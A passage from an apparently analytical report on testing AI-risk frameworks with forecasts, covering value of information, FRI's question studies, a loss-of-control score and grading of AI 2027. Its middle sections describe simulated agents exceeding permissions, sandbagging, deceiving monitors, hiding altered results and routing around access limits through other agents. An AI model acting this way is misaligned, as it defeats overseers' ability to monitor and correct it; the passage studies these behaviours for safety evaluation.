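Telling two forecasters apart this way takes many questions. Suppose the true probability is 70% on every question, one forecaster always says 70% and the other always says 50%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.04 per question, but the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about 0.18. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions. Five questions about one bank can't separate these forecasters, though a confident forecast that fails badly can still be informative.

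A forecast's score reflects the forecaster's skill as well as the framework's quality. A skilled forecaster may do well while ignoring the framework entirely, so testing the framework requires comparing the scores of probabilities derived from it with those of probabilities derived from a rival view.

### Conditional trees and the value of information

A *conditional tree* is a diagram of how a forecast would change as events unfold. It starts with the outcome's current probability and branches on whether an indicator occurs. Each branch may split again on a later indicator, and each ends with a new probability for the outcome.

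A tree might have one indicator, with a 20% chance of occurring. The outcome has a probability of 30% if the indicator occurs and 5% if it doesn't. The outcome's probability today must then be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

| | Chance | Probability of the outcome | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Indicator occurs | 20% | 30% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Indicator doesn't occur | 80% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |

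The expected squared error after we learn the answer, averaged over the two branches, is 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.08. It was 0.09 before, so we expect learning the answer to reduce the error by about 11%, even though one of the two answers would leave us less certain than we are today. This reduction is one measure of the *value of information*, which is how much we expect learning an answer to change a forecast of something else.

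FRI uses a different formula. Write U for the outcome and c for the indicator. The technical appendix to *Conditional Trees* defines the value of information with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With logarithms to base 2, D is 0.222 if the indicator occurs and 0.024 if it doesn't, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits. The maximum possible VOI is 0.469 bits, the *entropy* of a 10% probability, which is the value of learning the outcome itself. The institute reports the VOI as a "percent of max", the fraction of a person's uncertainty that the indicator is expected to remove. Here it is about 13.6%.

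Squared-error and logarithmic scoring differ more when the outcome is improbable. Suppose an event's true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. This mistake adds less than 1% to the expected squared error, but about 25% to the expected logarithmic penalty. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose logarithms in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, which is probably right for disaster forecasts.

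A high value of information doesn't show that the indicator causes the outcome. If many refused payments get through, we might expect losses at the bank because refusals don't work, or because a bank that tolerates this is badly run in other ways too. Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar example, in which a forecaster might become more worried on learning that a government had regulated AI, because something alarming had probably prompted the regulation. A framework's claims are usually causal, so a good conditional forecast supports them only if the rival explanation would have led to a different forecast.

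### Do interviews produce better questions?

FRI's researchers introduced conditional trees in 2024 as a way to find questions worth asking. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they had interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change the estimate a lot. Most interviews followed one path of growing danger through three dates. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

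Few of the interviewees had much practice writing resolution criteria, and a separate team did this for them. The team drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where the literal answer would be yes but the intended answer would be no, or the reverse. This produced 75 questions.

Eight superforecasters then rated the questions, spending about a minute on each of the 75 and about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. The researchers could compare 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

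The sample was small, and the near-term result compares only seven questions with six, rated by seven or eight people who all thought extinction very unlikely. A single enthusiastic rater could change an average substantially, and one helped raise the average of the top near-term question. The popular questions were also a weak comparison, because people are drawn to questions that are fun or important in themselves, and nobody had chosen these for what they would tell us about extinction. The average near-term question from the interviews was expected to remove only about 1.2% of a rater's uncertainty, even though this was nine times the figure for the popular questions.

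The ratings also depended heavily on who gave them. As a check, the researchers included a random question from the bottom half of the initial ranking, about AI systems buying goods by themselves. The superforecasters ranked it last among the questions for 2030, as expected, but a separate group of experts ranked it second. These groups were also small (four to six experts per question), but anyone validating a framework should ask both its opponents and its supporters which questions would change their minds.

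A bigger uncertainty is whether people will change their minds as they predict, since the ratings record only what the forecasters expected to think after learning an answer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the same people again once the 2030 questions resolve. Until then, the method has shown only that interviews yield questions people say would inform them, which is still useful.

### What 2030 can settle about 2100

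In April and May 2023, FRI also tried to find questions that would narrow the disagreement between two opposing camps. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, argued, and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

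The two groups' median forecasts started at 25% and 0.1% and ended at 20% and 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap.

The best question found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

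For that pair, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, a clear answer would do little to resolve their disagreement. Blake, a skeptic, put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.20% and would raise it to 0.22% if the answer was yes. Yael would go from 22.9% to 30.5%, widening the gap between them to about 30 points. Only a no would bring them closer, because it would lower Yael's estimate to 19.4%.

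A short-run question can settle a long-run dispute when the two sides disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. In a hypothetical case from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so their dispute would be settled in 2030. Another pair, Blake and Yael, disagree mostly about what the evidence would mean, so the evidence alone can't reconcile them.

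The groups expected the answers to some questions to widen their disagreement. One such question was whether well-known alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk, since the answer would sway the worried camp but not the median skeptic. For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The answer to such a question may predict a forecaster's future opinion very well while providing little evidence about AI.

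The weak results have several possible explanations. Seventy years is a long time, and the participants may have missed the best questions. The skeptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting their own forecast, expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The two camps may also interpret the same answer differently. On hearing that an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried person might picture a system defying governments, while a skeptic might picture a technicality in the resolution criteria.

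So a good record on questions about 2030 will do little to validate a framework's conclusion about 2100, at least for people who doubted it. The 5% applies to a single question, though, and a set of questions might do better. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react to several answers at once, so we can't tell from their data how much better. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* says that forecasts of short-run events help only if those events are precursors of the long-run risk. A Brier score can't show whether they are, because it measures only the accuracy of the forecasts.

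Short-run questions test a framework's short-run claims much better than its long-run ones. If a framework implies that a reviewer's refusal will stop a payment, and a third of refused payments go through anyway, that part of the framework is wrong whatever happens in 2100. Forecasters have also shown skill on questions about the next year or two, but Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters approach random guessing three to five years out.

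### Clusters of questions

Scoblic and Tetlock think that a set of scenarios can cover too many futures to guide anyone, while a forecast covers only one narrow event. They propose giving each scenario a cluster of short-run questions whose answers would suggest that this future is coming.

RAND has described four scenarios for China in 2050, called "triumphant", "ascendant", "stagnant" and "imploding". One cluster of forecasting questions for the "triumphant" scenario includes whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. No single answer should settle whether China is heading toward that scenario. But if forecasts on all the questions moved in the same direction, the United States might want to rethink its strategy,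 and could do so before any of the events had happened.

The variety of the questions matters as much as the quality of each one. If three questions would all get the same answer in a recession, they test little more than a single question about the recession would.

In the growth question, growth above 10% would have been strong evidence for a triumphant China, but a "no" would have been only weak evidence against it, because a triumphant China could also have grown by 6%. A cluster should therefore also include questions about events that are nearly certain under the scenario but not under its rivals.

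Others have since turned this proposal into a procedure. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman of RAND and Metaculus, describes one in which analysts write scenarios, break them down into drivers and signals, turn the signals into questions, and keep the questions with a high value of information. The analysts revise the scenarios as forecasts change. Most importantly for validation, they return to the original assumptions when an answer surprises them.

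Someone also has to be available to resolve the questions. The RAND program behind this work has ended, and RAND now keeps its forecasting site as a read-only archive. Anyone who writes questions for 2030 should say who will resolve them if the original team has gone.

AI models may reduce the work of writing questions, which would help because the interviews for *Conditional Trees* took a great deal of labor. In a small contest in 2023, Hickman had people judge questions without knowing who wrote them. On average, they found questions from a specially trained GPT-3.5 more informative than those from the human participants. *CruxBench* (2026) now scores AI models on the same skill. It compares a forecasting platform's forecast on the main question just before a crux resolves with the forecast afterwards. This measures how much forecasts actually changed instead of relying on people to say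 how much they would change, although other news in the same days could also move a forecast.

### What can get lost on the way

**A finished question may no longer match the claim it was written to test.** The top-rated question for 2030 in *Conditional Trees* began with an expert's worry that AI would lock many people out of control over their own lives in some important area, that this would do significant harm, and that the response would be inadequate. In the finished question, any one of five events is enough for a "yes". One is that AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's people from a non-trivial part of their money for a year. The criteria no longer require an inadequate response, so an overly strict fraud filter in a small country could produce a "yes" even if the government apologized and fixed it.

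Another expert proposed that "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as Carlsmith defines it, would exist by 2030. The question became whether Carlsmith would say he was at least 90% confident of this. That is easy to resolve, but the answer depends on his opinion as well as on the technology.

Drift can also make an important idea look worthless. Both camps in the adversarial collaboration cared about whether AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. One question on this required four peer-reviewed demonstrations in different domains, and its value was zero for the median person in each camp. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another couldn't tell who would judge them. The METR question covered much of the same ground and ranked highest. A low score may therefore reflect only the wording, so it's worth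 trying a second version before dropping the claim.

A simple precaution is to show the finished question to whoever made the claim and ask how the answer could be yes even if the claim is false, and how it could be no even if the claim is true. If either case is easy to describe, the question needs more work.

**Forecasts of separate claims don't determine the probability of the whole scenario.** The scenario depends on the combination of the five claims about the bank. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. If they fail together, for instance because the same budget cut removes the reviewers' time, training and authority, it could be as high as 90%. If no two ever fail together, it is 50%. Five well-calibrated forecasts are compatible with any figure in that range.

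The analyst can ask about the combination directly, as in "Will a reviewer's refusal stop at least 95% of the harmful payments that auditors later identify?" Or they can ask about each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold. McCaslin and colleagues went further and asked superforecasters about all sixteen yes/no combinations of their four top questions. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations, so in practice someone has to guess which interactions matter, and that guess comes from the framework being tested.

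**Easy questions can displace relevant ones.** A question is easier to write if an official statistic already exists, and easier to score well on if the answer is nearly certain. Among the popular questions that the superforecasters rated, those on AI-made movies and on language models playing chess had values that rounded to 0.00%. But a question that is very informative about a disaster may be answered too close to the disaster to be useful for judging a framework. The most valuable question in the study, at 6.34%, concerned AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response.

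At the bank, the easiest question is whether every large payment will have a named reviewer. A forecaster who says 99% and is right gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and a report full of such questions would make almost any framework look excellent. To prevent this, the bank can publish each question's value of information next to its score. Suppose the chance of a large loss is 10% overall and 30% without named reviewers. Learning the answer to the easy question would then reduce the expected squared error of the loss forecast by less than half a percent.

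## Predicting how current models will behave

Predicting how current models will behave is the quickest way to check a framework, because an evaluator can find out within days how a newly released model behaves in a given test, while a question about 2030 takes years to resolve. If harm depends on means, motive and opportunity, someone who has measured all three should be able to write down in advance which models will misbehave, in which settings and how often.

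A framework can get one of these right and the others wrong. It might rank models correctly but fail to predict which settings make them behave worst. It might also rank every model and setting correctly but get every rate wrong, which matters to anyone deciding whether a failure rate is tolerable.

Good predictions about current models would do little to validate claims about far more capable ones, and the same is true of a good record on questions about 2030. But if a company already uses a framework to decide what to release, bad predictions about current models would count heavily against that framework.

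### Grading the evaluator

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan proposes grading evaluators on their predictions of how models will behave. Developers test a model under limited conditions, but users then expose it to far more varied ones. Evaluators who understand how their results carry over to new conditions should be able to predict the results of tests they haven't run.

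Chan's main example is an imaginary licensing system in which a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator writes a second set of tests, with the same kind of task but more varied inputs. It describes these tests to the developer in detail but does not let the developer run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator then compares the predictions with the results. If the developer is right only about half the time, the regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

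Half is the right benchmark only if successes and failures are about equally common. If a model passes 90% of the tests, a developer who always predicts a pass will be right 90% of the time. Chan also suggests avoiding this problem by comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts such as the model's size. A developer who can't beat that group has learned little from its own tests. Frameworks can be tested the same way, by giving the framework to one group of forecasters and not to another.

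A regulator may want to punish developers more for underestimating a dangerous capability than for overestimating it. Chan points out that developers would then exaggerate their models' capabilities. He suggests also grading their reasoning, or penalizing those who repeatedly overestimate. Asking for probabilities and grading them with the Brier score would also remove the incentive to exaggerate, and the regulator could still be cautious when acting on the forecasts.

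Chan doubts whether making predictions is always worth the effort. A developer could run more tests instead, and if the model passed them all, it might not matter that some results were surprising. This is a good objection when deciding whether to release one model, but it is weaker when checking whether a framework is right, because extra tests without predictions can't show that the framework is wrong. Chan also notes that a developer needs to know what conditions the model will meet in real use, which his proposal doesn't test.

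### The loss-of-control score

Huang and colleagues ran the most complete test so far of a framework like means, motive and opportunity. They divide their three factors into 13 aspects and measure them with 29 tasks.

| Factor | Aspects | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias toward AI, sycophancy | Choose between an AI and an equally competent person |
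| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge of weapons of mass destruction | Fix real problems in software |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), deception, persuasion, sabotage | Recognize whether a monitor is present |

Every task gives a score from 0 to 1. The team averages the tasks within each aspect, averages the aspects within each factor, and multiplies the three factor scores to get the loss-of-control score. The 13 models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

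They then built 20 simulated scenarios in four groups. Agents can extend their own abilities or access without permission in the first group, harm competing programs in the second, hide a second aim behind normal work in the third, and get around restrictions with the help of other agents in the fourth. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion. In one example, the motive is bias toward AI, the capability is autonomy and the evasion is deception. An agent compares a conventional algorithm with an AI system, and the conventional algorithm performs better. The agent fails the test if it changes the results to favor the AI and hides the change from the monitor.

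Each scenario has 20 versions that differ only in surface details, which makes 400 cases for each model. Huang and colleagues predict a model's failure rate in a scenario by multiplying only the three aspect scores they based that scenario on.

| Comparison | Correlation between score and failure rate |
|---|---|
| 13 models, averaged over all scenarios | 0.84 |
| 260 pairs of a model and a scenario | 0.57 |
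| 65 such pairs within each of the four groups | 0.51, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.64 |

In a straight-line fit, the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in failure rates between models, but only about 32% of the variation between pairs. So the framework seems better at predicting which models fail than where they fail. Part of the difference is noise, because each pair's failure rate comes from only 20 cases. At a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about ten percentage points, so even a perfect framework would have a correlation below 1. For some models the score tracks failure rates across scenarios much better, with correlations of 0.81 for Kimi-k2.5 and 0.82 for GLM-4.7.

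### What else could produce a correlation of 0.84

If score and failure rate were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as the observed 0.84 would turn up in 13 models only about three times in 10,000. But the true value is uncertain. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and it assumes that the models are independent. Five of the 13 are Alibaba's Qwen models, which probably have a lot in common. Counting those five as one would widen the interval to about 0.40 to 0.97. The 260 pairs don't solve this problem, since they come from the same 13 models.

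The score and the scenarios also overlap. Huang and colleagues built the scenarios from the aspects in the score, and chose the risky actions in each scenario to reflect those aspects. Some component tasks closely resemble scenarios. For instance, two of the evasion tasks measure how often a model completes a risky job while attacking or confusing a monitor. Because of this overlap, the score can predict behaviour in the scenarios without explaining what causes it. That matters little to a developer who wants a cheap substitute for an expensive test, but it makes the correlation weaker evidence that motive, capability and evasion are the right three causes.

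Some of the tasks may not measure what their names suggest. For example, curiosity counts as a misaligned motive, and one of its two tasks records how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Asking raises the model's risk score, even though most users would want the model to ask.

A bigger problem is that some prompts ask for the risky act. Huang and colleagues publish excerpts from four cases. In one, the agent has standing instructions to keep a hidden copy of a dangerous file that the user wants destroyed. In another, the user tells the agent to go through a second agent to get access to a database that the first has no direct permission to open. Agents that did these things were at least partly following instructions, so it's hard to say how much of the failure rate in these two cases comes from the agents' own motives. The other scenarios may leave more of the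 choice to the agent.

A general willingness to follow dubious instructions could therefore explain much of the result. A compliant model would often fail in such scenarios, and would probably also score high on several of the component tasks, such as rewriting a harmful request so that it looks harmless. A high correlation is likely whether the three factors jointly cause the failures or compliance does, so the likelihood ratio between these explanations may be close to 1. Running the same scenarios without the instructions would help to separate them, because most of the failures should disappear if compliance is the main cause.

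Before running the scenarios, Huang and colleagues decided which actions would count as a failure in each one. They don't report having also fixed the formula, the list of tasks or any predicted failure rates by then. With so few models, being free to choose the formula later can matter. Someone who tried 20 unrelated formulas with no real connection to the failure rates, and kept the best, would typically get a correlation of about 0.5. Nothing suggests that the team did this, and it wouldn't easily produce 0.84, but choices of this kind could have raised the correlation somewhat.

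**Simpler predictors.** The team doesn't report how well capability, or any other single factor, would have predicted the failures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fail at different rates despite similar capabilities, but one pair of models isn't enough to tell how well capability predicts failures across all 13. Evasion is the most interesting factor to test alone, because it varies most between models and is already part of the definition of a failure. If evasion alone had a correlation of 0.80, motive and capability would have added very little, and 13 models would be too few to tell 0.80 from 0.84. The team already has the factor scores for every model, so it could make these comparisons without new experiments.

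A correlation doesn't test whether a framework can predict how often models fail. Predictions of 1%, 2% and 3% correlate perfectly with failure rates of 30%, 60% and 90%. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases, about twice the highest loss-of-control score any model received, so nobody should read the score as a probability. To turn scores into rates, the team would have to fit a line on some models and check it on others.

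### Changing the model

Huang and colleagues also used the framework to decide what to fix, which is a better test of its causal claims. Qwen3.5-27B scored above 0.3 on three of the five motives, namely self-preservation, bias toward AI and sycophancy. The researchers trained copies of the model on examples of good behavior for different sets of motives and ran the 400 cases again.

| Training | Average failure rate | Average on general ability tests |
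|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 86.2 |
| The highest-scoring motive | 28% | 85.2 |
| The three motives above 0.3 | 25% | 85.7 |
| All five motives | 25% | 83.5 |

Training on three motives reduced failures as much as training on all five, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. This supports the claim that the framework is useful, at least for this model, but it supports the causal claim less clearly. People had checked the training examples for safety, and such examples may make a model warier of dubious instructions in general, as we would also expect if the compliance explanation were right. The study lacks a comparison with a model trained only on curiosity and power-seeking, the two motives with low scores. If that model's failures had fallen just as much, the diagnosis would not have contributed to the improvement.

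The team also told the monitor which forms of evasion the untrained model was best at, but the failure rate fell only from 32% to 30%. It fell by 11 percentage points in the scenarios about competing programs and by 5 points in those about cooperating agents, so it must have risen in the other two groups combined. Using the better-informed monitor together with the training on three motives lowered the overall rate to 22%.

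The authors list three limits. Multiplying the three factors ignores subtler ways they may interact. All the failures happened in contained simulations, because a real loss of control would be fully visible only after containment had failed. The authors want more realistic simulations. The tasks will also need regular updates as agents get more tools and work together more often.

A harmful act that a monitor misses falls short of a loss of control, in which people would find it very hard to regain control. Models that recognize that they are in a simulation may behave differently outside it, and 400 cases are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a million uses.

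### How well people and models predict without a framework

A framework's predictions are useful only if they are more accurate than those people could make without it. There is now some evidence on how hard that is for ordinary tests of language models. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published test scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a data set called EVALCAST. They described each test, leaving out its name and any results, and asked other language models to guess the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

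For scores published in 2025, GPT-5's guesses were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for guessing the overall average every time. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.62 with the real scores. GPT-5 was more useful for ranking tests by difficulty. When two parts of the same test differed in difficulty, it picked the harder one much more often than chance, especially when the difference was large.

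GPT-5's training data might have included some of the scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that such leaks are common and make results hard to trust. Park and colleagues therefore included papers published after GPT-5's training data ended. The model's error was almost the same on 2025 scores as on those from 2023 and 2024, so memorization probably explains little of its success.

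In a small pilot, seven PhD students each guessed 20 scores from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average score, and GPT-5 did better than the students.

These results provide little evidence about whether forecasters can predict misbehavior. Only 63 of the 2025 scores came from safety tests, where GPT-5's average error was 15.8 points. Forecasts with errors that large would not distinguish a model that fails in 25% of cases from one that fails in 32%, and that difference was the whole effect of the training in the experiment on Qwen3.5-27B. Because EVALCAST covers only two target models, it mainly tests whether forecasters can tell which settings are hard and can't show whether they know which models are risky.

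Predicting the outcome of a new experiment may be harder still. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance at guessing which of two research ideas would work better, even with help finding relevant papers. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that models showed some skill at similar choices in other studies. It tests five newer models on the harder task of predicting the actual scores of 288 ideas.

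### Advance guesses about alignment experiments

In a few cases, researchers have asked people to predict the result of an alignment experiment before showing it to them. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it give "evil" answers to unrelated questions. Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his team ran a small survey before releasing the result. Respondents weren't told that the result was surprising, and they didn't predict it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* refers to a pre-registered survey in which experts also failed to predict the effect, and takes this as evidence that we poorly understand what models learn from their training.

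Evans wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted the effect either. Marks and colleagues' view that training selects one character from many would explain it naturally, since a character who gives harmful answers in one area is likely to be nasty elsewhere. But they published that view after the effect was known, so the effect is weaker evidence for it than if they had predicted it in advance.

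Surveys like this one probably make experts look worse at prediction than they are, because few people would survey experts about a result that everyone expected. Evans's team already had a surprising result when they ran theirs.

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer sample in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. They collected predictions before the results existed. For each of six new AI safety experiments, three or four researchers, including the person about to run it, predicted the answers to its main questions. When questions were weighted by importance, 39.8% of the answers were fully correct, 27.6% partly correct and 32.6% wrong. Ten AI models did about as well, getting 34% to 47% fully correct.

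Six experiments are not many, and researchers presumably prefer experiments whose results they can't predict. It would also help to know how a naive guess would score on the same questions. Still, these figures suggest that a framework can be useful without being very accurate. If people who used it got 60% of such questions fully right, it would be a real improvement over unaided experts.

### Testing a framework against its rivals

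A stronger version of the test by Huang and colleagues would collect three sets of written forecasts of the same failure rates before anyone runs the scenarios. The first would come from the framework, using a formula for turning scores into rates that the team fixes in advance. The second would come from the rival explanation, based on how often each model goes along with dubious requests in ordinary conversation. The third would be a naive baseline, such as the average failure rate of all earlier models.

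To keep the test independent of the score, researchers should use models released after the forecasters have fixed their formulas. People who haven't seen the list of 13 aspects should write the scenarios, and the prompts shouldn't ask for the risky act. The judges should count harmful acts and undetected harmful acts separately, so that evasion isn't part of every failure by definition.

The results for three new models might look like this (the numbers are invented):

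| | Framework | Compliance | Earlier average | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 45% | 40% | 30% | 42% |
| Model Q | 20% | 16% | 30% | 12% |
| Model R | 35% | 22% | 30% | 18% |
| Average error, in points | 9.3 | 3.3 | 14.0 | |

The framework's forecasts have a correlation of 0.90 with the observed rates, higher than the 0.84 that Huang and colleagues found, and they beat the naive baseline. But the forecasts based on compliance are nearly three times as accurate, which readers could not tell from the framework's correlation alone.

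Forecasters will learn most from cases where the framework and its rival disagree. Model R is the only one of the three models on which their predictions differ by more than five points, and it provides most of the evidence about which predicts better. A team could look for more such cases, for example by choosing models that have strong misaligned motives according to the component tasks but usually refuse dubious requests.

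Many frameworks have no formula, so people have to read them and make their own forecasts. *Predictive Credit* (2026) offers a design for this situation and applies it to explanations of machine-learning experiments. The same forecaster predicts a result with no explanation, with the explanation written for that experiment, and with one borrowed from another experiment. The borrowed explanation controls for the possibility that any extra text makes a forecaster think harder. If it helps as much as the right one, the content of the right explanation adds nothing.

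For the loss-of-control framework, some forecasters could receive a model's real profile of 13 aspect scores, others a different model's profile, and others none. The two profiles have to differ enough to lead to different predictions. In two of the data sets in *Predictive Credit*, about three-quarters of the borrowed explanations came from an experiment whose effect was in the same direction as the one being predicted, so even a wrong explanation could often suggest the right direction.

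The forecasts and the rules for scoring them should also be on record. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a machine-learning study that isn't about alignment, is a thorough example. The researchers recorded 14 predictions and their confidence in each. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. The researchers also kept the full text of every version of their plan. When an early result led them to revise it, they did not change their verdict on that result and applied the new version only to later experiments.

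*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models leave out important clinical information, publicly registered eight hypotheses before collecting the main data and later listed its departures from the plan. For instance, it had planned to give the models only the user's question but added a generic instruction to be helpful, and it never ran one of the registered checks. Because the original plan is public, readers can judge whether these changes matter.

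Even a well-designed test will have too few models. If the correlation stayed at 0.84, it would take about 65 independent models to raise the lower end of the 95% interval to 0.75. Few developers release independent models, so a team would have to forecast new releases for years to collect that many. Comparing forecasts on the same cases takes less data when one predictor is much better than the others, because all the predictors are scored on the same easy and hard models.

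## Grading a dated scenario against events

*AI 2027* came out on April 3, 2025. About twenty months of its story can now be checked against events, and several people have graded it. They mostly agree about what happened, but their scores differ a lot because they count it differently.

Many dated predictions can't be graded until their deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better if the company had also predicted intermediate events. *AI 2027* includes detailed predictions of this kind.

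### From events to a pace

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, graded its own 2025 predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method. The group writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly on track. If they are, it estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and makes its later forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

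The *pace multiplier* is the actual speed of change divided by the predicted speed, so a measure that moves exactly as predicted gets 1 and one that moves half as fast gets 0.5. The team graded 15 numerical predictions this way, grouped them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave an overall pace of about 65% of the predicted speed.

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
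| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 stretches this to about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

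The method's third step has a gap: the team gave no rule for deciding when events have diverged from the scenario. Without one, the team can always explain a slow year by lowering the multiplier. Some errors also aren't differences in speed. For example, a smaller lead between companies is a different situation from the one in the scenario, and it probably leaves the leader less room to slow down for safety. One reader complained that the team didn't even say which company it thought was ahead.

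### How grading choices move the answer

Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a pace of 75%. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, depending on the details. The direct average is higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The team preferred categories because it is less certain what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much there will be, and because it can observe achievements directly. That reasoning is sensible, but the choice affects the timeline. Before any other adjustment, the scenario's takeoff would start about four months earlier and end about seven months earlier at 75% than at 65%.

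The SWE-bench result depends on both the starting and final scores. The team started from 72%, but LessWrong reader tdko (2025), in *tdko's shortform*, put the best score at the time of publication at about 64%. Another early review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), used a final score of 80% for August, while the team gave the same model 74.5%. A simple way to compare these choices is to calculate the share of the predicted gain that had happened by the end of August.

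| Starting score | Score in August | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| 64% | 74.5% | 50% |
| 72% | 80% | 62% |
| 64% | 80% | 76% |

The higher scores probably come from letting the model make several attempts at each problem, so the last two rows may mix two scoring methods. *Checking in on AI-2027* also called a score of 82% in late September "remarkably close", since it was three points short and one month late. But a month is a fifth of the five months between publication and the end of August, and the model still hadn't reached the target.

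METR defines a model's **time horizon** as the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take people. In August 2025, GPT-5 could do tasks of about 25 minutes with 80% success. A graph published with *AI 2027* projected about four hours by the end of that year, and tdko called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the forecasting model behind the graph.

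The graph contained an error. The AI Futures Project found a pace of 0.66 against the published curve and 1.04 against a typical run of the underlying model, chosen from runs in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The second figure is a fair test of the model if the new data did not influence the correction. But readers had only the graph, so 0.66 is the right grade for the published forecast.

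The team's score for how much AI speeds up AI software research was 17%. The blog Second Thoughts took this to mean that the speed-up was 17% of what the authors had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in April 2025, and that the score compared a new estimate for 2026 with the old one for 2025.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the authors originally thought AI was speeding up research by 10% and would soon speed it up by 22%. They now think the speed-up started at zero and has reached 12%. It has risen by two of the expected twelve points, or 17%, if measured from the old starting point of 10%, but by all twelve if measured from zero. The authors were wrong about the level but possibly right about the trend, and a single multiplier can't express both.

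### An outsider's count

An independent tracker, kept by someone with no connection to the authors, follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In April 2026 its tally was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

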